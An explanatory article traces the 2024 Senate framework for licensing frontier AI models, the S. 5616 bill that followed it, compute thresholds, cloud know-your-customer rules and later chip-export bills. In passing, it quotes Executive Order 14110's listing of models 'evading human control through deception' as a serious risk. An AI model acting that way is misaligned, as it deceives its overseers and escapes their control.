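# The 2024 Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework for federal oversight of extreme AI risks

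## Where the proposal came from

On April 16, 2024, four United States senators proposed that the federal government license each of the most powerful future artificial intelligence (AI) models before its developer could release it. They were Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah; Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island; Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas; and Angus King, an independent from Maine. They published a two-page outline, which they called a framework, and a covering letter to the senators leading the chamber's work on AI. They wanted to keep AI from helping anyone carry out a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack. They called these dangers "extreme risks" and left other concerns about AI to other proposals.

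The framework became a bill eight months later. On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Hassan's office, the sponsors said they had crafted the bill from the framework. They also changed a good deal. The bill never left the Senate Commerce Committee. *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a tracker page from the American Institute of Physics's science policy service, lists introduction as the only action. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended, two weeks after it was introduced.

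Under the framework, a company would have needed a license each time it wanted to release a new model of the kind the senators had in mind, rather than a general license to develop AI.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model ordinarily means one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) gives ChatGPT, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. The senators' two-page text, which survives in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), uses a narrower definition with two requirements. The developer must have used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and the model must be either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators described such models as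 "still yet to be developed", so by their own account the proposal did not cover the chatbots in use in April 2024.

An AI model learns by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, as it works through its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros. An enormous data center performing 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach it at top speed. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical top speed.

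The framework is concerned with weapons but sets its threshold in computing operations, mostly because nobody can reliably say in advance what a model will be able to do, while a developer can say roughly how much computing a training run will use. Computing on this scale is also hard to hide. It takes thousands of advanced chips in one place and a great deal of money, so a rule that starts at 10^26 operations affects a few very large companies and almost no one else. A government can also ask chip sellers and data center owners for information about who is using them.

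Still, the number of operations is only a proxy for danger, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number. The senators allowed for this, at least in principle, by promising to re-evaluate the threshold regularly.

A Senate framework has no legal standing. Any group of senators can publish one, usually to collect reactions before they draft a law, and nobody votes on it. A bill is the draft law itself, with defined terms, deadlines and penalties. The Senate gives it a number and refers it to a committee, and it becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. A bill also has to settle questions that a framework can leave open. In the framework, the senators suggested four options for where to put the "oversight entity", their name for the federal body that would hold the new powers. In S. 5616 they had to pick one, and they gave the secretary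 of commerce 180 days from enactment to set it up. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, mistakenly labels the framework as "enacted". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, correctly described it in April 2024 as "not yet a piece of formal legislation".

### The Senate's search for a policy

Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, started the process in June 2023. He thought ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with AI, and he promised private meetings with experts, called the AI Insight Forums. He also formed a small bipartisan group to lead the work, as reported in Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). Its other members were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. By its own account, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held three briefings for senators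 that summer and nine forums in the fall, with more than 150 experts, on subjects from copyright to elections to national security.

More than 60 senators attended the opening forum on September 13, 2023. According to Axios' *Schumer previews the next AI forum* (2023), companies, labor groups and advocates at the forum agreed that the government must regulate AI, but how to do it remained an open question.

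The eighth forum, held on December 6, 2023, was the closest to the framework's subject but drew far fewer senators. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla besides the hosts. The topic was what Schumer called "doomsday scenarios", and he began by asking each of the seventeen guests for a "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that highly advanced AI ends in disaster. Some answered zero. Others refused to answer, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that the outcome, unlike the weather, depended on what people decided. The group then discussed nuclear and biological weapons, thresholds for acceptable risk, and possible regulatory bodies for AI. The series ended that day, and Rounds told reporters that it was now up to the committees to say what interested them. Romney, Reed, Moran and King released their framework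 four months later, on their own and not on behalf of any committee.

By then licensing already had two prominent sponsors in Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who led the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Inside Global Tech (2023) dates the announcement of their plan to September 8, 2023, while Roll Call puts it in August. Under the text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit the developer. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted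 to restrict exports to China and Russia, label deepfakes, protect children and let people sue over AI harms.

The 2024 framework is much narrower than Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal, which would have licensed companies, including some with products already on the market, and held them accountable for a long list of harms. Romney and his colleagues kept the license but tied it to the release of individual future models, and the reviewer would consider only four dangers.

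### The two hearings of September 2023

The four senators cited two hearings in their letter. At one, on September 7, 2023, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research center, addressed the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. The senators quoted his warning that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could develop "a novel chemical, biological, or cyber threat". They quoted him accurately, but the warning takes up only part of one paragraph in the eight-page *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023). Most of the rest argues for a government program, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, to build AI for science and security. Stevens did not ask for licensing, but he did suggest that the Department of Energy, as a "trusted neutral party", could work out how to assess the risks of other developers' models and pass the methods on to regulators.

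The September 19 hearing is a better candidate for the framework's starting point. It took place before the Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on emerging threats and spending oversight, with Hassan as chair and Romney as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). Romney's written *Opening Statement* (2023) raises the questions of whether the country should consider licensing the most advanced models and, if so, who should issue the licenses and who should need them. The framework later tried to answer these questions.

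His spoken remarks were blunter. He placed himself "in the camp of being more terrified about AI", according to the official record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023). He then listed ideas he had heard from others: that countries reach an international agreement, that Congress create a separate agency, that experts test each new generation of AI for abuse before its public release, and that the government track where powerful chips go. He was unsure whether some of these ideas were realistic, but all of them appear in some form in the April 2024 documents.

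Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described something close to the framework's structure. Oversight, he testified, had to reach the hardware, the training and the release of a model, because once a developer publishes a model in full, nobody can stop its spread. His recommendations followed that order:

- Owners of very large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, would report them to the government and apply know-your-customer rules, which are duties to identify and vet the people who use the computing.
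- Developers would protect their models against theft and leaks, both during training and after it.
- Independent assessors would examine each frontier model before training, at intervals during training and again just before release. A model that they judged unsafe could be held back until its developer fixed the problem. Alstott compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches.

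The four senators divided their framework into hardware, development and deployment. They probably drew on Alstott for this design, but this is a guess, because in their letter they cited the hearing for its warnings and did not credit him with the design.

Alstott also told Romney that most uses of AI already had a responsible agency, such as the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars. The exception, he said, was an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed, which no part of government had clear authority to deal with. A law meant to fill only this gap would look much like what Romney and his colleagues proposed.

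The other witnesses had different priorities. Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought that the information needed to make dangerous pathogens was already very easy to get, and that other measures, such as screening DNA sequences, probably mattered more than worrying about chatbots. This is a real objection, and the senators only partly answered it. They conceded in their letter that a dedicated person could find much of the information online, but replied that AI could gather it in one tool for people without expertise. Murdick also wanted the government to list the powers its agencies already had before it added new ones. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, worried more about staffing. He said the government had too few people who understood AI or biosecurity to run an ambitious program.

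Romney doubted that senators could write technical safeguards at all. He said he understood about half of what the witnesses had recommended, and that even this might be an overstatement. If he were running a company, he said, he would first put someone in charge and tell that person to hire the experts. The framework similarly describes the powers of an oversight entity and the kind of specialists it should employ, and leaves those specialists to devise the tests.

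### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, before Congress acted, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies (Federal Register, 2023). The part relevant to the framework covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large, widely applicable models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

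Biden told the Department of Commerce to collect regular reports from companies developing such models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the models' weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output.

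Until the department settled on its own technical conditions, the duties applied to these cases:

| What the company had | Interim threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data center | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with fast internal connections |

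The senators took their main threshold from this table and acknowledged doing so, but they left out the lower threshold for biological models. A model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations would have had to be reported under the order but would have fallen outside the framework.

The larger difference was that these reporting rules required a company to tell the Department of Commerce about a worrying test result, but did not require it to wait for permission before release. A later president could also rescind the executive order, and Biden's successor did so on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

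### The four senators and their letter

Most of the four senators came to the subject from work on national security. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee, according to the committee's announcement, *Reed, Wicker Announce SASC Subcommittee Assignments for 118th Congress*. King sat on the same committee and chaired its subcommittee on strategic forces, which deals with nuclear weapons. He also co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose recommendations on cyber defense led to the post of National Cyber Director. Romney, who was soon to retire from the Senate, sat on the emerging threats subcommittee. In his public statement, Moran emphasized keeping American innovators ahead of the country's adversaries.

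The four senators addressed their letter to Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young. The Office of Senator Angus King published the full text in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). The senators cited warnings from federal agencies, the British government and outside researchers that AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They then summarized Biden's order and asked Congress to consider "a permanent framework". They hoped it would also be the basis for coordination with other countries, but they named no treaty or partner.

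The senators then promised industry that any action by Congress would allow American companies to keep an advantage over foreign adversaries, and that new requirements would "not bar new entrants". They did not explain how they would keep the second promise, beyond limiting the requirements to the largest and most advanced models.

The senators acknowledged that the framework was a first draft. They called the letter an attempt to start a dialogue and said they needed comments to write something that could become law. Bridger Beal-Cvetko of the Utah broadcaster KSL wrote in *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* (2024) that the letter had few specifics. The two-page outline was more specific. People could send comments to an address in Romney's office until May 17, 2024, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate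 Extreme AI Risks*, the release from Reed's office.

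## What the April 2024 framework proposed

The senators organized their outline around three stages of a model's development: acquiring chips, training, and release. Developers and their suppliers would have had to keep the government informed during the first two stages, but developers would have needed permission only for release. The outline fills about a page and a half of the official copy (U.S. Senate, 2024). The senators used "would" for most of the duties but "could" or "potentially" in a few places, apparently because they had not decided.

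### The models it covered

The framework defined a frontier model as one that was trained using more than 10^26 operations and was either general-purpose or intended for use in biological or chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work.

A general chatbot trained with 3 × 10^26 operations meets both conditions, even if its developer never considered biology. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations only to forecast the weather does not, because it is neither general-purpose nor meant for one of the listed fields. A protein-design model trained with 10^25 operations is also excluded because it falls below the compute threshold, even if it could help someone make a toxin.

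Whether the framework covers a model is less clear in other cases. The condition for specialized models depends on the developer's intent, and a company training an enormous model for drug discovery might or might not call that bioengineering. The senators also did not explain how to count operations when a company trains an existing model further. If one company used 9 × 10^25 operations to train the original and another used 2 × 10^25 to train it further, the total would exceed the threshold, although neither company would have exceeded it alone.

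The senators also described the dangers slightly differently in the letter and the outline. In the letter, they asked developers to guard against "the development of" biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. In the outline, they wrote more broadly of "threats" of these four kinds. A model that helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers with ordinary tools would be a cyber threat, but that would hardly count as developing a weapon.

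### Hardware: reports from suppliers

Under the hardware clause, companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would report large purchases, or large amounts of use, to the oversight entity. They would also have to know and vet all their customers, "particularly with respect to foreign persons". The senators did not settle what counts as large, but they suggested the level in Executive Order 14110, presumably its threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second.

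Know-your-customer rules require a bank to establish who is opening an account before it handles the money. A chip seller or cloud company would similarly confirm the customer's identity, find out who controls the customer, check those names against government blacklists, and consider whether the stated purpose makes sense. For example, a seller should worry if a newly registered trading firm orders 20,000 advanced chips but cannot name a data center to put them in. The seller could then ask more questions, refuse the order, or alert the government.

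The reports would also have helped the oversight entity detect developers who tried to avoid the license by not disclosing that they were training a frontier model. Such a developer would still need chips, and if a cloud company reported that one customer had used 100,000 of them for two months, officials could contact that customer.

Under this arrangement, a company that designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centers, as Google does, may have no supplier in a position to report it. Biden's order avoided this problem by requiring reports from whoever acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. Jeff Alstott had also wanted owners to report. The senators did not explain why they moved the duty to suppliers.

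### Development: notice before training

A developer would notify the oversight entity when it was developing a frontier model and before it began a training run. It would not need a license to train or have to wait for an answer. The senators gave the entity no power to object at this point and set no minimum period between the notice and the start of training.

The senators kept only the last of the outside examinations that Alstott had recommended, the one just before release. This reduced the burden on companies, but it also meant that the government might not test a dangerous model until it was finished.

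During development, developers would have to build in safeguards against the four extreme risks and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks and theft of the model. The senators gave no examples of safeguards. Common ones include removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring for users who keep making them. The security standards also matter for the license, because limiting who may use a model does little good if someone has already stolen a copy.

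The senators were less sure about reporting requirements, writing only that developers "could be required" to report on their safeguards and security. Without such reports, the oversight entity would know that training was under way but perhaps little else until the developer applied for a license.

### Release: the tiered license

Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would "undergo evaluation and obtain a license from the oversight entity". The evaluators would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so they could not block its release over bias, copyright infringement or threats to jobs. This limit is probably the framework's strongest protection for companies.

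The license would then set how widely the developer could share the model. The senators gave examples instead of a full scale:

- A low-risk model could get a license for open-source deployment, in which the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and alter the model.
- A higher-risk model could get a license for use by vetted customers, or for "limited public use".

These examples do not clearly include the way most companies release leading chatbots, which is to keep the weights on their own servers and let anyone with an account use the model. That is broader than "vetted customers" and narrower than open source. It might count as "limited public use", but the senators did not define the phrase. They also did not mention models too dangerous to release at all, although a licensing body could presumably refuse a license.

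In *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*, Beal-Cvetko compared the tiers with the European Union's AI rules, which place riskier uses of AI under closer scrutiny. The resemblance is loose, because European lawmakers sorted AI mainly by its use, while the four senators wanted to sort models by who could safely have them.

Open release is a separate matter because it is irreversible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer or repair a faulty safeguard, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals, so evaluators would have to assess what the model could do without its safeguards. The senators told evaluators to look at safeguards and separated the tiers by "low risk" and "higher risks," but did not explain how safeguards should affect a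 model's tier.

### One model, from chips to license

Suppose a developer wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. It rents 120,000 advanced chips from a cloud company, and each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. The cluster's top speed is then 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, a little above the level in the executive order. If the training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, it takes

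3 × 10^26 ÷ (4.8 × 10^19) = 6.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about 72 days.

The cloud company vets the developer and reports the rental. The developer notifies the oversight entity and starts training without waiting for approval. Ten weeks later, it has a model, which it has kept under the required security and fitted with safeguards. It must now apply for a license before going further.

Suppose the evaluators find that the model, even with its safeguards removed, gives an attacker hardly more help than a search engine. The oversight entity could license it for open release. Once the developer posts the weights and people around the world copy them, the government has no practical control over the model.

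Suppose the chips and the 72 days are the same, but the evaluators find that the model can talk a non-expert through the difficult steps of making a chemical weapon. Its safeguards stop most attempts but not all. The entity could license the model for vetted customers only, perhaps drug companies and university laboratories whose identity the developer has checked. They would use it over the internet while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. The developer could not publish the weights or open the service to everyone, at least until it had better safeguards and a wider license.

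The amount of computing is the same in both cases. It determines whether the government examines the model, and the results determine who may use it.

The hardware report is easier to avoid than the license. With 60,000 chips instead of 120,000, the same run takes about 145 days, and the cluster's top speed falls to 6 × 10^19, below the level in the order. The cloud company might then have nothing to report. The developer would still have to give notice and get a license, but the oversight entity would have to rely on the developer's honesty. Counting a customer's total use over several months would fix this, and the senators' reference to "usage" could be read to allow it.

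### What the senators left open

The senators did not say how evaluators should measure risk. Evaluators could consider everything a model can do, or only what it adds to what people could already do with books, search engines and older models. The letter suggests the second method, since the senators worried about what AI would add to information already online. A model could easily fall into different tiers under the two methods.

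The framework also sets no deadline for the review. The developer in the example spends 72 days on training and could wait longer than that for an answer. A slow office could keep a model off the market without refusing it a license, leaving the developer with no formal decision to contest. If the office did issue a decision, the framework provides no right to appeal it. A company that applied for open release but was approved only for release to vetted customers would have to seek a remedy under general administrative law.

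The framework also set no fine or other punishment for a company that skipped the notice or released a model without a license. S. 5616 filled some of these gaps eight months later.

The senators meant to cover only future models, but they did not say whether "future" meant after the framework's release, after the passage of a later law or after the new oversight entity opened. If a developer published the weights of a model above the threshold in the meantime, a licensing requirement could not recall them. The senators also did not address updated versions of a licensed model, or what the entity could do if researchers found a dangerous ability after release. The entity would have to study unforeseen challenges and report them to Congress, which is a slow way to deal with a model already in use.

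Gaps like these are normal in a two-page draft for comment.

### What became of the hardware rules

The Department of Commerce was already working on rules like those in the hardware clause. On January 29, 2024, eleven weeks before the framework came out, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies and pointed out that other industries already had them. The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", the renting of servers, storage and networks over the internet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) lists two main duties for American providers and their foreign resellers: running a program to identify foreign customers, and reporting any foreign transaction that could result in a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

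Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the duty might cover every sufficiently large model. The secretary of commerce could also exempt some providers and restrict or prohibit service to customers from certain countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Providers would have had a year to set up their programs, according to a summary on Mondaq.

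The senators wrote in their letter that cloud providers "must report" foreign training runs, but this requirement was still a proposal in April 2024. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* explains that the proposal created no immediate obligations, and the public could comment on it until April 29.

Commerce seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in a copy from March 2025, and a tracking site's entry for the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final version. In September 2024 the department proposed another rule, which would require developers of very large models and owners of very large clusters to report regularly. This rule was closer to what the senators wanted, because it applied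 to American companies training models in the United States. But it relied on Biden's executive order, which Donald Trump rescinded four months later.

The department then turned to exports. In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, partly to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centers outside China. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, a companion rule on due diligence followed a day later and included a know-your-customer form. On May 14, 2025, one day before companies had to comply in full, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* compares this to throwing out a toaster before buying a new one, because with the rule gone, no export control would restrict renting computing as such.

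Some vetting survived as guidance. Under a policy statement issued with the announcement, a company may need a license if it knows that its chips or cloud services will be used to train models for Chinese parties for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction, according to Kharon. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* interprets this as a duty to investigate when a customer looks suspicious. This is much weaker than what the senators proposed, since a supplier that sees nothing wrong has nothing to report. In March 2026, Commerce also withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

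Congress has been more active. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that Commerce does not treat cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company that cannot legally buy a chip may be able to rent it. The bill would close this gap. An earlier version passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026).

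Some arguments for the bill would have been familiar to the four senators. In the floor debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Baumgartner of Washington warned that adversaries could rent chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction and automated cyberattacks. The bill would let Commerce require a license for foreigners to access hardware remotely when it judged the use a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The license would not cover releasing a model.

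Three other bills were close to passage by early December 2026. Support for export limits was growing after a scandal involving Megaspeed, a partner of the chipmaker Nvidia that the government suspects of helping China get restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to put three of them in the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century but had not yet passed this one.

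| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; limit Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill (Faisal) |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill (Faisal) |
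| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill (Faisal) |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce control foreign use of restricted chips over a network | Passed the House in January (Crowell & Moring) |

All four bills concern foreign buyers, foreign users or equipment abroad. None would require a cloud company to report that an American customer was training a frontier model in the United States. There has therefore been plenty of support in Congress for vetting foreign customers, as the senators wanted, but not for their plan to use hardware reports to find large domestic training runs.

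The Chip Security Act goes further than the framework in one respect, because it would track chips after they are sold. A seller can vet a buyer in Malaysia and still not know that the buyer has shipped the chips on to China. Under the bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, Commerce would have up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, lists periodic inspections and location signals among the options, and objects that a smuggler could prepare for inspections held on a regular schedule. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection is sensible.

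Location signals can work by having a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

Chipmakers have disagreed, at least in public, about whether such tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's own staff had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing to support this, and as a cosponsor he wants the bill to pass.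 Nvidia has since given his account some support. According to Faisal, the company announced in the week that Scott endorsed the chip measures that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track its processors for government audits.

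## What the December 2024 bill kept and changed

The senators dropped the licensing requirement when they turned their framework into a bill, S. 5616. Under the framework, a developer would have needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Under the bill, the developer would test the model and send the results to a new office in the Department of Commerce, and could then release the model unless the office prohibited the release. The senators kept the compute threshold and the focus on weapons. They also added deadlines, penalties and appeals, which were not in the two-page outline.

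The table compares the April outline with the U.S. Senate text of the bill.

| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations; general-purpose or intended for a sensitive field | Same threshold; general-purpose or designed for outputs in a sensitive field; accessible to users in the United States |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
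| Overseer | Four options | AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce |
| Chips and cloud computing | Large suppliers vet all customers and report large purchases or use | Suppliers vet foreign customers; owners report large data centers |
| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight entity | No notice |
| During development | Safeguards and security; reports possible | Government standards for red-teaming and security; reports required |
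| Before release | Evaluation and license | Developer's own evaluation, notice to the office, optional 90-day review |
| Possible results | License for open release, vetted customers or limited public use | Release goes ahead, or the office prohibits it |
| Challenging a decision | Not addressed | Rereview by the office; appeal to the secretary of commerce |
| Penalties | Not addressed | Up to 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day |
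| Money | Not addressed | $50 million authorized |

### Changes to the definition of a frontier model

The framework covered specialized models "intended to be used for" bioengineering and three other fields. The bill is broader, covering models "designed to produce outputs" in biology, chemistry, nuclear development, cyber capabilities or radioactive materials. A company training an enormous model for drug discovery might have argued that the framework did not apply, but it could hardly deny that the model's outputs related to biology.

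The senators fixed an inconsistency in their April documents by adding radioactive materials to the bill. In the U.S. Senate copy of their letter, they described an "alarming study" in which a researcher got a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, so it is a radiological weapon, not a nuclear one, and did not clearly fit any of the framework's four risks.

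The requirement that a model be "accessible to users in the United States" is also new. It extends the bill to foreign developers who offer their models to Americans. But the wording is awkward, because the bill regulates models before the public has access to them. The senators presumably meant models that a developer plans to offer in the United States, but a company's lawyers might have argued otherwise.

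The bill partly settles how to count operations when one company builds on another's model. It refers to the "total quantity" of computing used in training, and it counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular purpose) as a developer. If a startup downloaded a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and used another 10^20 to adapt it for legal work, it would add less than a millionth of the total, but its version would still be above the threshold. Read literally, the bill would require the startup to meet the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards and to evaluate its version before releasing it. The senators repeated that they did not want to keep out new companies, but the bill doesn't exempt small changes like this one.

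The bill also made the threshold harder to change. Biden's order, as printed in the Federal Register, let the secretary of commerce update the technical conditions when needed. Under the bill, the secretary would recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years, and they would take effect only if Congress passed them. The secretary would have to consider what models could do when making recommendations, so a future Congress might have moved away from counting operations.

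### The office and its standards

An Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety would run the AI Safety Review Office. The president would choose someone with national security experience, and the Senate would have to confirm the choice. The office would work with eight other agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, and each would lend it at least one employee for a year or more.

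The Under Secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, presumably to compete with AI companies for staff. Gregory Allen had raised the shortage of such staff at the 2023 hearing. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy described "a team of 50 technical experts" in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), but 50 is only the maximum number of these special hires, and the office could be larger or smaller. Its staff would need expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The senators left chemistry off this list, although chemical weapons are one of the five risks. The Under Secretary could add it.

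The timetable was tight, because most of the office's rules were due within a year of the bill becoming law. If the secretary of commerce used all 180 days allowed for setting up the office, its staff would have about six months to write the standards, design the evaluation and issue regulations. In the meantime, developers could release models without evaluating them, because no official evaluation would exist yet.

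The bill called for three sets of standards:

- For red-teaming, the Under Secretary would set required practices, which could address only the five risks and would apply during training and the preparation of training data.
- For cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would develop or choose standards for protecting model weights and other sensitive information. The senators set no deadline for these.
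- For know-your-customer rules, the Under Secretary would tell sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing what to find out about foreign customers. This would include the customer's name, internet address and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), and where the customer would use the product.

Developers would have to report how they were following the first two sets of standards, which the framework had left optional.

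The April framework would have required checks on all customers, but only by companies supplying large amounts of computing. The December bill requires checks only on foreign customers but sets no minimum size for the supplier. Read literally, it covers a small web-hosting company that rents one cheap server to a student in Lisbon, though the Under Secretary could perhaps have written an exemption for such companies into the standards.

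A foreign buyer could also avoid the checks fairly easily by setting up a company in Delaware and ordering chips through it. The bill treats any company organized under American law as a United States person, so it would not require the seller to ask who owned the company.

### What the office would know about training

The senators removed the duty to notify the government before training, so the office would not have known what anyone was training in large data centers. They replaced the framework's reports of large purchases and heavy use with a simpler duty for owners of large data centers to report each facility's location and the owner's name. This would have covered companies that run their own chips, which the framework might have missed. But the senators left out the requirement in Biden's order that owners also report how much computing power they had.

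Owners would have to report a data center if its theoretical capacity was 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a data center exactly at this threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A data center half as large would take about 58 days at the same 40 percent utilization, and its owner would not have to report it. A developer could therefore train a covered model in about two months without using any facility on the office's list.

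The senators also did not specify how to count operations. A chip performs more operations per second when it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* raised this problem about Biden's order, which used the same threshold, and guessed that the White House meant 16-bit numbers, the usual choice in the industry. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. A data center would need 100,000 of these chips to reach the threshold if 16-bit operations are counted, but only 50,000 if 8-bit operations are counted.

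Commerce had already dealt with part of this problem in the rule it proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule measured capacity "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The senators included neither point in their bill three months later.

The same proposed rule would have required the notice that the bill lacked. Every quarter, companies would have told Commerce about any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and they would have had 30 days to answer its questions. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. The senators gave no reason for leaving out the notice. They may have expected Commerce to collect it anyway, but the proposed rule lost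 its legal basis a month later, when Trump rescinded Biden's order.

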